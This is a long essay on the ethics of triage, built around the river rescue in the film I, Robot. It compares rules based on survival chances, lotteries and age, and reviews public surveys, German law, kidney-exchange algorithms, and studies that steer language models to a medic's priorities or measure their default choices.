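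Suppose two patients will die without a ventilator, and the hospital has only one available. With it, a woman who uses a wheelchair would have a 60% chance of surviving, and the other patient would have a 50% chance. If the hospital's scoring system treats her wheelchair as a sign of general frailty and puts her chance at 40%, the other patient will get the ventilator, and the expected number of survivors will fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Correcting the mistake would be fairer to her and would also save more lives, so someone who wants only to maximise survivors has no reason to oppose it.

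The choice is harder when the forecast is accurate. Suppose the woman really does have a 50% chance of survival, because of years of poor medical care, and the other patient has a 60% chance. Holzer and colleagues point out that prognosis tends to be worse among disadvantaged groups, so a rule based on prognosis will put them at a disadvantage even if nobody has made a mistake. They describe proposals to use lotteries, give disadvantaged patients extra points, or drop scores such as SOFA. But these proposals reduce the expected number of survivors. Giving the woman the ventilator reduces it by 0.1, which means about ten more deaths over a hundred similar choices.

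Holzer and colleagues discuss some critics who would not accept even 1,001 deaths instead of 1,000 for the sake of social justice. Holzer and colleagues would accept some additional deaths if the policy corrected a large enough injustice, and they think the answer depends on the society and on how long the policy will last. This is a reasonable position, but anyone programming it would have to decide how many deaths are too many.

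A more modest proposal is to ignore small differences in prognosis. A doctor could follow prognosis when one patient has a 90% chance of survival and the other has 10%, but treat two patients as equal when their chances are close. Disadvantaged patients would then lose ventilators less often over a few percentage points. This is a moral argument for sorting patients into SOFA bands, to be weighed against the loss of accuracy.

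Disability raises another problem when planners count quality of life. Broome's example is Oregon's plan to ration publicly funded health care by ranking treatments. In 1992, the federal government rejected an early version, partly because it thought the ranking undervalued the lives of disabled people. That objection was about what a year of life with a disability is worth, so more accurate survival forecasts would not have answered it.

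### The film's case under different rules

We can now compare what these views would have the robot do. The table assumes that whoever it leaves in the water will drown.

| Rule | Chance that the robot goes to Sarah | Spooner's chance of surviving | Sarah's chance of surviving | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expected survivors | 0% | 45% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Most expected years of life | 0% | 45% | 0% | 0.45 |
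| Lottery weighted 45 to 11 | 20% | 36% | 2% | 0.38 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 22.5% | 5.5% | 0.28 |
| Equal chances of surviving | 80% | 9% | 9% | 0.18 |
| Youngest first | 100% | 0% | 11% | 0.11 |

Counting the years each person would have left does not change the robot's choice, which may surprise people who say it should have considered how young Sarah was. Suppose that Spooner would live another 40 years if he survived, and Sarah another 70. Saving him then has an expected value of 18 years (0.45 × 40), against 7.7 years for her (0.11 × 70). The rule would favour her only if she had more than 163 years ahead of her or he had fewer than about 17.

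In the weighted lottery, Spooner has 45 of the 56 tickets and Sarah has 11. The robot therefore has about a 20% chance of going to her, but she has only about a 2% chance of surviving, because the rescue would probably fail. The lottery still gives her some chance, and its expected number of survivors is considerably higher than a coin toss's.

The coin toss gives them equal chances of a rescue attempt, but his chance of surviving is still about four times hers. This distinction doesn't arise in the drug case, since anyone who gets enough of the drug will live. Bradley, in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, reads Taurek as relying on the principle that everyone should have the same chance of survival, and that this chance should be as high as possible. At the river, the robot could satisfy that principle only by going to Sarah about 80% of the time. Each would then have about a 9% chance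 of surviving. Compared with the coin toss, this raises her chance by about 3 percentage points and lowers his by about 14, which seems a serious drawback of this kind of equality.

Only the last rule always sends the robot to Sarah. A rule that multiplied her chance of survival by five would also send it to her in this case, but would send it to Spooner if her chance fell below 9%. If Spooner wanted either rule, his complaint was about which rule the robot followed, and a programmer could have changed that rule.

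### Whether a programmed rule is "only optimising"

A programmer could implement any row of the table in a few lines of code. A program for the weighted lottery would draw a whole number from 1 to 56 and send the robot to Spooner if the number was 45 or lower. The maximising claim is therefore false if it means that computers can only maximise survival figures. A defender of the claim might reply that the program is still only optimising, and that its makers have changed what it optimises.

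This reply is wrong about the coin toss, at least if optimising means giving each outcome a score and choosing the action with the highest average. If the program gives a score of a to trying to rescue Spooner and b to trying to rescue Sarah, a coin toss between them has an average score of (a + b)/2. This can't be higher than both a and b, so the program never gains by tossing. When the scores are unequal, it should choose the person with the higher score, and a robot that deliberately tosses a coin instead isn't optimising in this sense.

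An absolute prohibition rules out an option entirely. If a hospital program had a rule against taking a ventilator away from someone who is using it, the program would remove that option before comparing the others, however many lives the transfer would save.

The reply can still hold if the program also scores fairness. For example, if the program adds 0.2 for tossing a coin, the toss scores 0.48 (0.28 + 0.2) and beats going straight to Spooner, which scores 0.45. The program is then maximising something, but we could also say that Taurek maximises the equality of people's chances, and that almost anyone with consistent principles maximises something. If "optimising" covers all of them, the word no longer distinguishes computers from humans.

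Some people may still suspect that the program understands neither why the coin toss is fair nor that the river was a genuine dilemma, in which any choice would wrong somebody. These doubts are about moral judgement and would arise whatever the program maximised.

### What members of the public choose

When researchers have asked people to choose between patients, most have preferred the one with the better chance of survival. This casts doubt on the part of the popular claim that holds that people look beyond the percentages.

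In *Which factors should be included in triage?* (Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues, 2020), 763 people from the UK imagined that they were intensive care doctors with one ventilator and two patients. In most scenarios, the patients differed in a single respect. Respondents could choose either patient or toss a coin.

When the survival chances were 80% against 10%, 40% against 10%, and 20% against 10%, between 72% and 93% of respondents gave the ventilator to the patient with the higher chance. The 40% and 10% pair is close to the figures in the film. When the chances were 51% and 49%, about half tossed a coin. Respondents treated age similarly. When survival chances were equal, between 71% and 79% preferred the younger patient if the age gap was large, but 65% tossed a coin between patients aged 72 and 71. They seem to have mostly used the coin to settle near-ties, which fits the middle position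 better than Taurek's.

Wilkinson and colleagues also asked people which policy they would choose if a relative was going to need a ventilator but they didn't know whether the relative would have the higher or lower chance of survival. Ninety percent chose to treat the patient with the better prognosis. This supports the argument that maximising survivors is in everyone's interest before they know the prognosis, at least among people who can imagine not knowing it.

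Their answers about disability are more troubling. In three of four scenarios, they were about as likely to toss a coin as to favour the patient with less or no disability. But when one patient had a profound learning disability, 74% chose the other patient. This is a reason to ask which public preferences are defensible before copying them into a program.

Because the patients usually differed in only one respect, this survey can't show how people trade one consideration against another. Keßler and Krumpal (2025) measured these trade-offs in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*. They recruited 1,998 people in North America and Europe through an online panel and showed each person ten pairs of patients who needed the same ventilator. A computer assigned eight characteristics to each patient at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each characteristic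 changed a patient's probability of being chosen. In the first five pairs, participants had to choose a patient.

| Characteristic | Compared with | Change in the probability of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of survival | 20% chance | +29.9 |
| 50% chance of survival | 20% chance | +18.6 |
| Aged 75 | Aged 25 | −28.3 |
| Aged 50 | Aged 25 | −11.5 |
| Has children | No children | +9.4 |
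| Vaccinated | Not vaccinated | +7.7 |
| Does volunteer work | Does not | +3.8 |
| Overweight | Not overweight | −3 |
| Has a disability | No disability | −1 (not statistically significant) |

Survival and age had the largest effects, and these were similar in size. Whether a patient was already on the ventilator had no detectable effect, although ethicists and lawyers argue about it a lot. The results suggest that most participants would have sent the robot to Spooner, since a survival advantage of 30 points had a larger effect than being 25 years younger. But that is a guess, because the youngest patient in the experiment was 25, and people may feel differently about a child.

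In the other five pairs, participants could also leave the decision to chance. They chose this option in 20.3% of pairs, and 61.6% of participants chose it at least once. Keßler and Krumpal also asked them to rate the fairness of different procedures from 1 to 6. Average ratings ranged from 2.4 for a lottery to 5.0 for choosing the patient with the best prognosis. "Sickest first" got 4.2, even though it will often favor the patient with the worse prognosis. Participants presumably saw something fair in both of these last two procedures, so a hospital that wanted to follow public opinion would still have to decide between them.

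The people in these studies made hypothetical choices, had time to think and knew the exact chances. Telling someone a percentage and little else probably encourages them to use it, and Keßler and Krumpal warn that people may choose differently in real emergencies. The studies don't show that following the percentages is right, but they are good evidence against the idea that humans naturally reject choosing this way.

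### Germany's ban on weighing lives

German constitutional law is closer to Taurek's view than these respondents were. The constitution makes human dignity inviolable, which German courts and lawyers take to mean that the state may not weigh one life against another, or many lives against a few.

The leading case concerned hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the air force to shoot down a passenger plane if this was the only way to stop hijackers from using it to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down that power on 15 February 2006, partly because of the limits on using the armed forces inside Germany. It also held that shooting down the plane would treat innocent passengers and crew as mere objects in an operation to save others. It made no difference that they would probably die within minutes,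 because the constitution protects a life equally however long it is likely to last.

This judgment was about killing people, and a rescuer who goes to one car doesn't kill the person in the other. The court ruled on triage on 16 December 2021, after people with disabilities complained that the law did nothing to protect them if ventilators ran out. It agreed that parliament had to act. But it did not object to using a patient's chance of surviving the current illness as a criterion, so long as doctors did not treat disability as a sign of a poor prognosis. It also said that the ban on weighing lives did not in itself prevent parliament from setting criteria for allocating scarce treatment.

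A German law in force from December 2022 allowed doctors to choose between patients only by their current and short-term probability of survival. Doctors could not consider age, disability or how long someone would live after recovering, and they could not take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Although Germany is known for refusing to weigh lives, the law told doctors to use much the same figure as the robot in the film.

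Some doctors challenged this law, and the court declared it void in a decision of 23 September 2025. It held that the law restricted doctors' professional freedom and that the individual states, not the federal parliament, had the power to make such rules. The decision therefore didn't settle whether short-term survival is an acceptable criterion, and it left in place the duty to protect disabled people.

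Under a strict ban on weighing lives, a program could still find casualties, check which of them need help and could benefit from it, and choose between them by lot or by order of arrival. At the river, it could toss a coin. If the law allows comparisons of short-term survival, as the court seemed to accept in 2021, the program could send the robot to Spooner. Under either reading of the law, it could not give Sarah priority for being a child, so the robot that Spooner wanted would probably be unlawful in Germany if the state operated it.

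Germany has had to apply these ideas to self-driving cars. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry rejected any programming that chooses between potential victims by age, sex or physical condition. It also rejected offsetting one victim against another, but thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justified. A 2021 law on autonomous driving forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when a car cannot avoid endangering somebody's life.

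The commission's distinction is easiest to defend before an accident, when nobody knows who will be in danger and everyone benefits from a rule that reduces injuries. It is harder to defend to someone the car hits because two people were standing on the other side of the road. The programmers may have written the rule years earlier without anyone in mind, but the result for that person is the same as if someone had counted lives on the spot.

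## Programs that follow a person's moral priorities

Programmers who write a rescue rule years in advance can take its moral priorities from a written principle, estimate them from a survey, or copy them from a particular person, such as an experienced medic. Researchers have tried all three. The results bear on the maximising claim because a program that follows someone's priorities may help a patient who would rank second on survival figures alone.

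### Written rules

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes the use of written principles as a top-down approach. Programmers start with a general principle, give the computer the facts of a case, and have it work out what the principle requires.

The most famous example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from the stories that gave the film *I, Robot* its title. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. At the river, two people are in danger and the robot can reach only one, so it will break the law whichever person it saves. It needs another reason to choose Spooner, and in the film it compares their chances of survival.

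The philosopher W. D. Ross wrote a more flexible list of seven basic duties, including keeping promises, justice and helping others, any of which could give way to another. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg find this plausible but hard to program, because the concepts are vague and a computer needs some way to resolve conflicts between duties. Suppose a rescuer has promised to return for a man on a roof, who has a 50% chance of survival with help, and then finds a stranger with a 60% chance. Whoever is left will die. A program needs a rule for whether the promise outweighs ten percentage points of survival, and Ross's list doesn't include one.

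Someone could supply the figure, but others would dispute it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think this is the biggest problem with the top-down approach, because moral theorists disagree about which principles to start from.

### Weights learned from surveys

One approach is to ask many people for their moral judgements. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked visitors whom a self-driving car should hit when it could not avoid hitting somebody. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* that the experiment collected millions of judgements from hundreds of thousands of participants, and that other researchers have since used these judgements to build models of individual and collective preferences.

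The philosopher John Harris objected that the popularity of a choice does not justify it. In the British ventilator survey, for example, 74% of respondents passed over a patient with a profound learning disability. Defenders of surveys can reply that public opinion matters even if it doesn't prove what is right. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that the public pays for public hospitals, which gives people some right to have their values represented. That seems a reason to consult the public, but not to adopt whatever the majority prefers.

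Surveys have also influenced an experimental program for allocating kidneys. Many patients who need a transplant have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but isn't compatible. Two such pairs can sometimes swap. For example, a husband who can't donate to his wife might give a kidney to another patient, whose sister gives one to the wife. Nobody can find the best arrangement by hand when there are hundreds of pairs and a swap may involve three or four of them, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use programs.

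Kidney exchange programs usually maximise a weighted total of transplants, using weights chosen by a committee. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to replace the committee's judgement with a more systematic method.

The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four characteristics of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty people said it should consider age and ten said it should not, but the researchers had used age as an example, which probably raised the number in favour. Fifty-three people said it should consider diet, drug use and other health-related behaviour, and 44 said it should consider general health. Only 18 mentioned dependants, so the researchers kept just the first three.

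They then described eight imaginary patients, each aged 30 or 70, who had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and who either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. A new group of 289 people chose between every possible pair. The researchers used the answers to calculate a score for each patient:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
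|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. The estimated probability that a respondent will choose patient A over patient B is:

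A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)

For example, when neither patient has had cancer, the model predicts that respondents will choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old light drinker 60% of the time (0.103 ÷ 0.173). If the younger patient has also had skin cancer, the prediction falls to 34%. So most respondents would favor a patient who is forty years younger despite heavy drinking, but not if that patient has also had skin cancer. A program with these scores can reproduce that trade-off.

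The scores reflect how consistently respondents preferred one patient to another, not how much each life is worth. The first patient's score is more than four times the second's because respondents nearly always preferred the first patient. But even a slight preference can be almost unanimous. For example, everyone might prefer a patient with a 51% chance of survival to one with a 50% chance. Freedman and colleagues also never asked anyone to choose between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another. They therefore use the scores only to break ties.

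The first stage of their program treats all patients as equal and finds the largest possible number of transplants. The second stage picks the arrangement with the highest total score among those that achieve this number. The program never reduces the number of transplants to favour a patient with a higher score, so Parfit could accept its first stage, but Taurek could not.

In simulations covering five years, about 62% of pairs found a match under both the ordinary program and the new one. Under the ordinary program, the rate was about the same for all eight kinds of patient. Under the new one, patients of the most popular kind found a match nearly twice as often as those of the least popular. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those in which the patient has type O.

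Using the scores only to break ties has a stronger effect than it sounds. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, the results hardly changed. A patient who was slightly less popular lost out about as often as one who was much less popular.

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. The respondents may not represent the public, and they had no expert advice on, for example, the prognosis for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. John Dickerson, a computer scientist on the team, said in The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?* that he didn't think any of them advocated fully crowdsourcing organ allocation.

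### Combining principles with survey data

Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the kidney program, and Skorburg propose a more ambitious use for surveys. A transplant surgeon told them about a call that woke him at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and he had a few minutes to decide which patient would receive the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to review the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

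A program could help a surgeon in this position by predicting what he would have decided in better conditions. Developers could build it bottom-up, by training it on thousands of moral judgements without specifying which features of a case matter. They wouldn't have to choose a moral theory, but they would need an enormous amount of data, and the program might be unable to give a patient any reason for its choice that a human would recognise.

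Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer a hybrid method. Researchers first ask people which features of patients should and should not count, and add others that moral philosophers have proposed. They then construct cases in which those features conflict, such as an older patient with young children against a younger one without, and ask who should get the kidney. Respondents can choose a coin toss instead, which shows when they consider the differences too small to matter. A program learns from these choices how much weight each person gives each feature.

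The program can also learn that one feature changes the importance of another. For example, having five children might count in a patient's favour, but not if the patient has a conviction for child abuse. A scoring system that gave a fixed number of points per child would count the children in both cases.

The program would then correct the surgeon's judgements for ignorance, confusion and bias. Researchers can estimate the effect of ignorance by giving some respondents more medical information than others and comparing their choices. They can reduce bias by hiding a patient's race. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would leave the final decision with the surgeon, who would have more reason for confidence if the program agreed with him and reason to reconsider if it didn't.

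This answers part of Harris's objection, because it doesn't treat every majority preference as correct. But researchers need a way to decide which influences on a judgement are biases, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg rely partly on what most respondents say should be irrelevant. That works well for race, which hardly anyone defends as a criterion, but it would work badly for a prejudice that most people endorsed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that no survey can establish which features should count, and they regard the program's answers only as evidence about what is right.

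### Instructing a language model

Using a language model is quicker, because someone can describe a moral priority in a few sentences and tell the model to follow it without changing the model. In the Moment, a DARPA research programme, has tested this approach on medical triage. The programme aims to find out whether people are more willing to hand difficult decisions to an AI system that shares their priorities.

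The programme calls a measurable priority of this kind a decision-maker attribute. A program set to choose as a particular person with known attributes would choose is an aligned decision-maker. ("Aligned" here means only that the program matches that person.)

An early data set from the programme contained 62 triage scenarios written by cognitive scientists. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, describe its six attributes:

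| Attribute | What a person with a high level of it tends to do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules even when an exception looks sensible | 3 |
| Fairness | Treat people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Accept a somewhat worse average result for less spread | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stay with current patients rather than switch to new ones | 12 |
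| Moral desert | Favour patients who have acted well or were not to blame | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Try to save the most people | 21 |

The computer described in the maximising claim would have a high setting on the last row, and even that setting is optional. Some settings conflict. For instance, fairness here requires a medic to ignore people's past actions, while moral desert requires the medic to reward them, so a medic can't consistently do both.

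In one scenario, an ambulance worker has just loaded a wounded armed robber when her partner reports a second patient in equally serious condition, the shop clerk the robber shot. The ambulance has room for only one of them. Keeping the robber counts as high continuing care, and unloading him to take the clerk counts as low. When prompted to give continuing care high priority, the small language model Llama 2 13B chose to keep the robber.

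The researchers scored a model by how often its choices matched the target. A model that gives the same answers regardless of its instructions will score about 50% overall, because an answer that matches the high target in a scenario will usually miss the low one. Without instructions, Llama 2 13B matched 49.4% of the high targets and 50.6% of the low ones. When given a description of the attribute and the target level, it matched 79.6% and 76.1%.

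Repeated sampling raised the scores further. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers asked for five answers under the target instruction and five under its opposite, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first. Suppose a model has a habit of choosing option B. It picks A twice and B three times when told to be fair, and B all five times when told to be unfair. A majority vote under the fair instruction would choose B, but after subtraction A has 2 votes and B has −2, so the program chooses A. Subtraction largely cancels out the model's habit, so the choice depends mainly on how far the instruction moves the model. This method raised Llama 2 13B's scores to 83.0% on high targets and 86.4% on low ones. Sampling five answers under the target instruction alone made almost no difference.

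Falcon 7B, another small model of the period, barely improved with either method. In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report frequent errors in the data set, which they revised and expanded to 200 scenarios.

Even a correct label may not reflect the reason for a choice. In another of the original scenarios, a medic with an inexperienced assistant has six casualties. They can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance of survival, or treat three each, giving the medic's patients a high chance and the assistant's a low one. The data set labels the second plan as risk averse, which is defensible. If the chances are 50% in the first plan and 80% and 20% in the second, both have 3 expected survivors, and if the patients' fates are independent, the total varies less under the second. But a medic might choose the first plan because it treats all six people alike, and the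 choice would then be recorded as a taste for risk.

The instructions also work better when they ask for a high level of an attribute than for a low one. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o, a much more capable model from 2024, reason step by step, it matched 87% of high targets but only 47% of low ones. A more structured method, in which the model listed the relevant facts and weighted them before choosing, raised these figures to 90.5% and 68%. Hu and colleagues had suggested that models may lean towards the high end of these attributes by default. A model that tends to be fair may therefore fail to imitate an unfair medic, though it might make better decisions than that medic would.

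Still, there is clear evidence that a program can put another priority above medical need when instructed to. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a car has hit a thief and the person who tried to stop him, and the thief has the more serious injuries. Without instructions, the language model chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When instructed to value moral desert highly, the same model chose the other person and gave greater "moral merit" as the reason. Across four newer models, instructions raised the average match with the original data set from about 50% to between 66% and 75%. The largest model did slightly worse than the smallest, so size alone doesn't seem to make a model easier to steer.

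"High" and "low" describe a person only crudely, so the programme's developers moved on to finer settings. Kitware, one of the companies involved, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the language model now rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, instead of picking the action itself. Arithmetic then selects the option closest to the target. Suppose a medic's concern for merit is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If treating a victim before a more badly wounded attacker scores 0.9 and treating the attacker first scores 0.1, the distances from the medic's score are 0.6 and 0.2, so the program treats the attacker first. Because the program minimises its distance from a person's priorities, survivors count only as far as that person cares about them.

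### Whether medics trust programs that share their priorities

The later evaluation of In the Moment involved military medics. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured four attributes:

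- merit focus: how much priority depends on a patient's moral responsibility for the situation
- affiliation focus: how much priority depends on a patient's closeness to the medic's own unit
- personal safety: how much priority medics give to their own safety when triage is dangerous
- search or stay: how far medics prefer looking for more casualties to treating the ones they have.

Participants first made choices that revealed their own attributes. The researchers then showed each participant decisions by a program aligned with those attributes, a baseline program not aligned with any particular attributes, and a program with very different priorities. Participants rated their trust in each decision-maker and chose which one they would rather delegate to.

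People who had to choose between the aligned program and the baseline chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This impressive result exactly matches the target that Kitware gives for the programme's second phase, up from 60%. The evaluation team was part of the programme, so an independent repeat would be useful.

The link between alignment and trust was much weaker. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.22 when the programs matched participants on a single attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Other influences might include how trusting each medic is in general and whether the program's medical decisions looked competent.

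The two findings are compatible. A harsh medic might give the aligned program 2.5 out of 5 and the baseline 2, while a generous one gives them 4.5 and 4. Both would choose the aligned program if forced to pick, yet alignment accounts for only about 6% of the variation among the four ratings. The rest comes from the difference between the medics. The preference was widespread, as the 85% figure shows, but the correlation suggests that it was not very strong.

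McVay and colleagues also put medics into virtual-reality emergencies, where they could act more freely. The attributes measured earlier predicted some of their behaviour, including the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated. This suggests that the written questions, which offered only two answers, measured more than how people answer such questions.

Britain has run its own trials using the programme's methods, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025. According to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's article *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the factors of interest were merit, affiliation, and the quality and quantity of life a patient could expect. Participants worked through scenarios at a desk and then in virtual reality. They also reviewed the decisions of a lead medic whose priorities either matched their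 own or did not, and learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI system.

Concealing this prevented participants' feelings about machines from affecting their ratings, but it also means the trials can't show whether the same medics would knowingly delegate to a computer. Dstl gave no results when it described the trials in March 2026, saying only that it expected them to inform further research.

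A program that matches a person's choices in a test may also fail to match them elsewhere. Keswani and colleagues note that many programs model people as adding up weighted considerations, while interviews show that many people use rules with thresholds. Suppose a medic will never take a patient out of an ambulance. A program that gives continuing care a large weight will match her choices nearly every time. But if unloading one patient would save six others, the weights could favour unloading him, which she would never do.

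Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 Americans about 16 uses of AI. For some uses, including medical allocation and military targeting, a clear majority preferred a system that reasons as a thoughtful person would to equally accurate ones that reason differently or can't explain themselves. For most of the 16 uses, no clear majority had this preference.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate to a program should consider its priorities, the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions it can take. A medic might reasonably delegate to a program whose priorities differ slightly from hers if it could detect internal bleeding that she would miss. A program that shares her priorities could also be dangerous if she trusted it so much that she overlooked its medical mistakes.

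### Favouring one's own unit

A medic's priorities can be wrong, and a program aligned with the medic will still follow them. Suppose two soldiers need the only available place on a helicopter. Evacuation would raise the chance of survival from 20% to 40% for the soldier in the medic's own unit, and from 10% to 60% for the soldier in a different unit. If the medic's affiliation focus, the attribute for favouring one's own unit, is strong enough, both the medic and the program will choose the first soldier, even though evacuation would help the second more.

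The software has succeeded by the programme's measure because it copied the medic accurately. The results suggest that this will make her trust it slightly more. But her choice saves an average of 0.3 fewer people than sending the other soldier would, or about thirty fewer over a hundred such decisions.

Researchers on these projects disagree about how to classify a medic's preference for treating members of her own group. McVay and colleagues treat affiliation focus as a measurable difference between medics. Hu and colleagues consider favouring one's own group unfair, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg list favouritism towards oneself, family and friends among the common sources of moral error. A program built on Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method would try to remove the preference, while one built to match the medic would try to preserve it.

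Some arguments support the medic. Soldiers may take necessary risks more readily if they trust their own medic to come for them, and many people admire loyalty to comrades. Taurek would let the owner of a drug give it to a friend rather than to five strangers. But the helicopter doesn't belong to the medic, and she is deciding on behalf of an army that owes care to both soldiers. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 also allows only urgent medical reasons to justify treating one wounded person before another, and this rule covers enemy wounded.

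The British trials used a milder version, in which the casualties' injuries were comparable. Loyalty would then only break a tie, as the survey scores do in the kidney program. This wouldn't reduce the expected number of survivors, but neither would a coin toss, which would give the soldier from the other unit an equal chance.

Even if the medic may favour her friends, she probably cannot pass this permission to a program. Her excuse is her relationship with them, and the program has no friends. The attribute for personal safety raises a similar problem. A medic under fire has some right to protect her own life, but a robot that copied her caution would be protecting a machine. If the program instead gave orders to another medic, it would use her tolerance for danger to decide how much danger he should face.

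An army could fix affiliation focus at zero in every medic's program and let the other settings vary. The trust results suggest that medics who favour their own units would then like the program less, though perhaps only slightly, since the correlation was about 0.22. The army would be overruling those medics on moral grounds, and would need a reason that didn't depend on how closely the program matched their priorities.

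## How language models choose when lives compete

Setting a medic's affiliation focus to zero is an instruction about values. Most people who ask a language model for help give no such instruction. They describe the patients and ask what to do, and the priorities in the answer come from the model's training. If the maximising claim were true of present models, those answers would be based on the patients' chances of survival.

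Several 2026 studies of these default priorities found that the models tended strongly towards equal treatment, and that details with little bearing on survival could change their choices. But some of the studies held the patients' prospects equal or left survival out, so they are better evidence of what else affects the models' choices than of how much survival matters to those choices.

### Justice and expensive treatments

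*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 imaginary cases about rare diseases, where doctors often have little evidence and a single dose of gene therapy can cost more than $2 million. Each case ended with two actions that a doctor could defend but that served different standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting the patient's own decision) and justice (sharing scarce care fairly). The text never named the principles, and the models had to answer with only A or B.

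For each principle, the researchers calculated a win rate:

win rate = cases where the model chose the action serving that principle ÷ cases where the principle was one of the two in conflict

Justice had the highest win rate in every model, from 57% in Qwen3-14B to 70% in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. The rate for avoiding harm varied more, from 31% to 58%. When autonomy conflicted with beneficence, the models tended to choose autonomy. These are only tendencies, since even DeepSeek-V3 chose against justice in 30% of cases.

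Justice can mean several things, so Zhao and colleagues divided it into helping those in greatest need, correcting for disadvantage, distributing resources equally, and doing the most good overall. When the models chose justice, they usually chose to distribute resources equally. The researchers conclude that models respond too little to how ill a patient is.

This result is hard to interpret because equality is defined as whether an expensive therapy is justifiable when it uses a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Suppose a committee can spend $2 million on gene therapy for one infant or on 40 operations, each of which raises one patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The operations add 4 expected survivors, and the therapy can add at most 1. A committee that refuses the therapy might care about equal shares, or it might be counting survivors. A model's single-letter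 choice to refuse is consistent with either reason. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the maximising claim than it first appears.

The principle a model chose also varied with who was deciding in the story. The association between the type of decision-maker and the chosen principle was 0.504 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The association between the model and the chosen principle was only 0.067, so the choice differed little among the 11 models. Among the GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was.

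Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias, and worry that models will give committees and patients whatever advice suits their roles. They may be right, but they did not test the effect of changing only the decision-maker in a case. Of the GPT models' 357 answers to cases involving justice, 324 were about committees. Autonomy therefore probably conflicted with justice more often in committee cases, and the models usually favored justice. Running each case twice, once with a committee and once with a patient, would show how much of the effect comes from the role.

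### Blame and the allocation of kidneys

The people whose judgements went into the experimental kidney program favoured patients who drank little. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They used 12 models and ran seven of them both with and without an extended reasoning step, for a total of 19 configurations. Each model played a study participant and read about two patients who needed the same kidney. Patient A had no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or, in some versions, eaten badly. People had answered the same questions in an earlier study.

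People and models gave almost identical ratings of Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 5. But people gave the kidney to Patient A 67.6% of the time, while models with extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time and models without it 24.7%. Most model configurations chose a random draw in nearly every trial.

The models also rated it more unfair than people did to decide on the basis of Patient B's behaviour (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9). Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. When one of these rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose a draw, it usually acknowledged the responsibility in its reasoning and then set it aside for the sake of fairness. The written reasoning may not accurately describe what produced the choice, but it makes it less likely that the models had overlooked Patient B's responsibility.

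Choosing at random did not lower the expected number of survivors here, because the two patients were medically alike. A program that always maximised survival and broke ties at random would have given the same answers. British respondents in the ventilator survey also tended to toss a coin when patients were nearly equal. The models' answers seem to have differed from those of people in the kidney study on whether past drinking makes two patients unequal.

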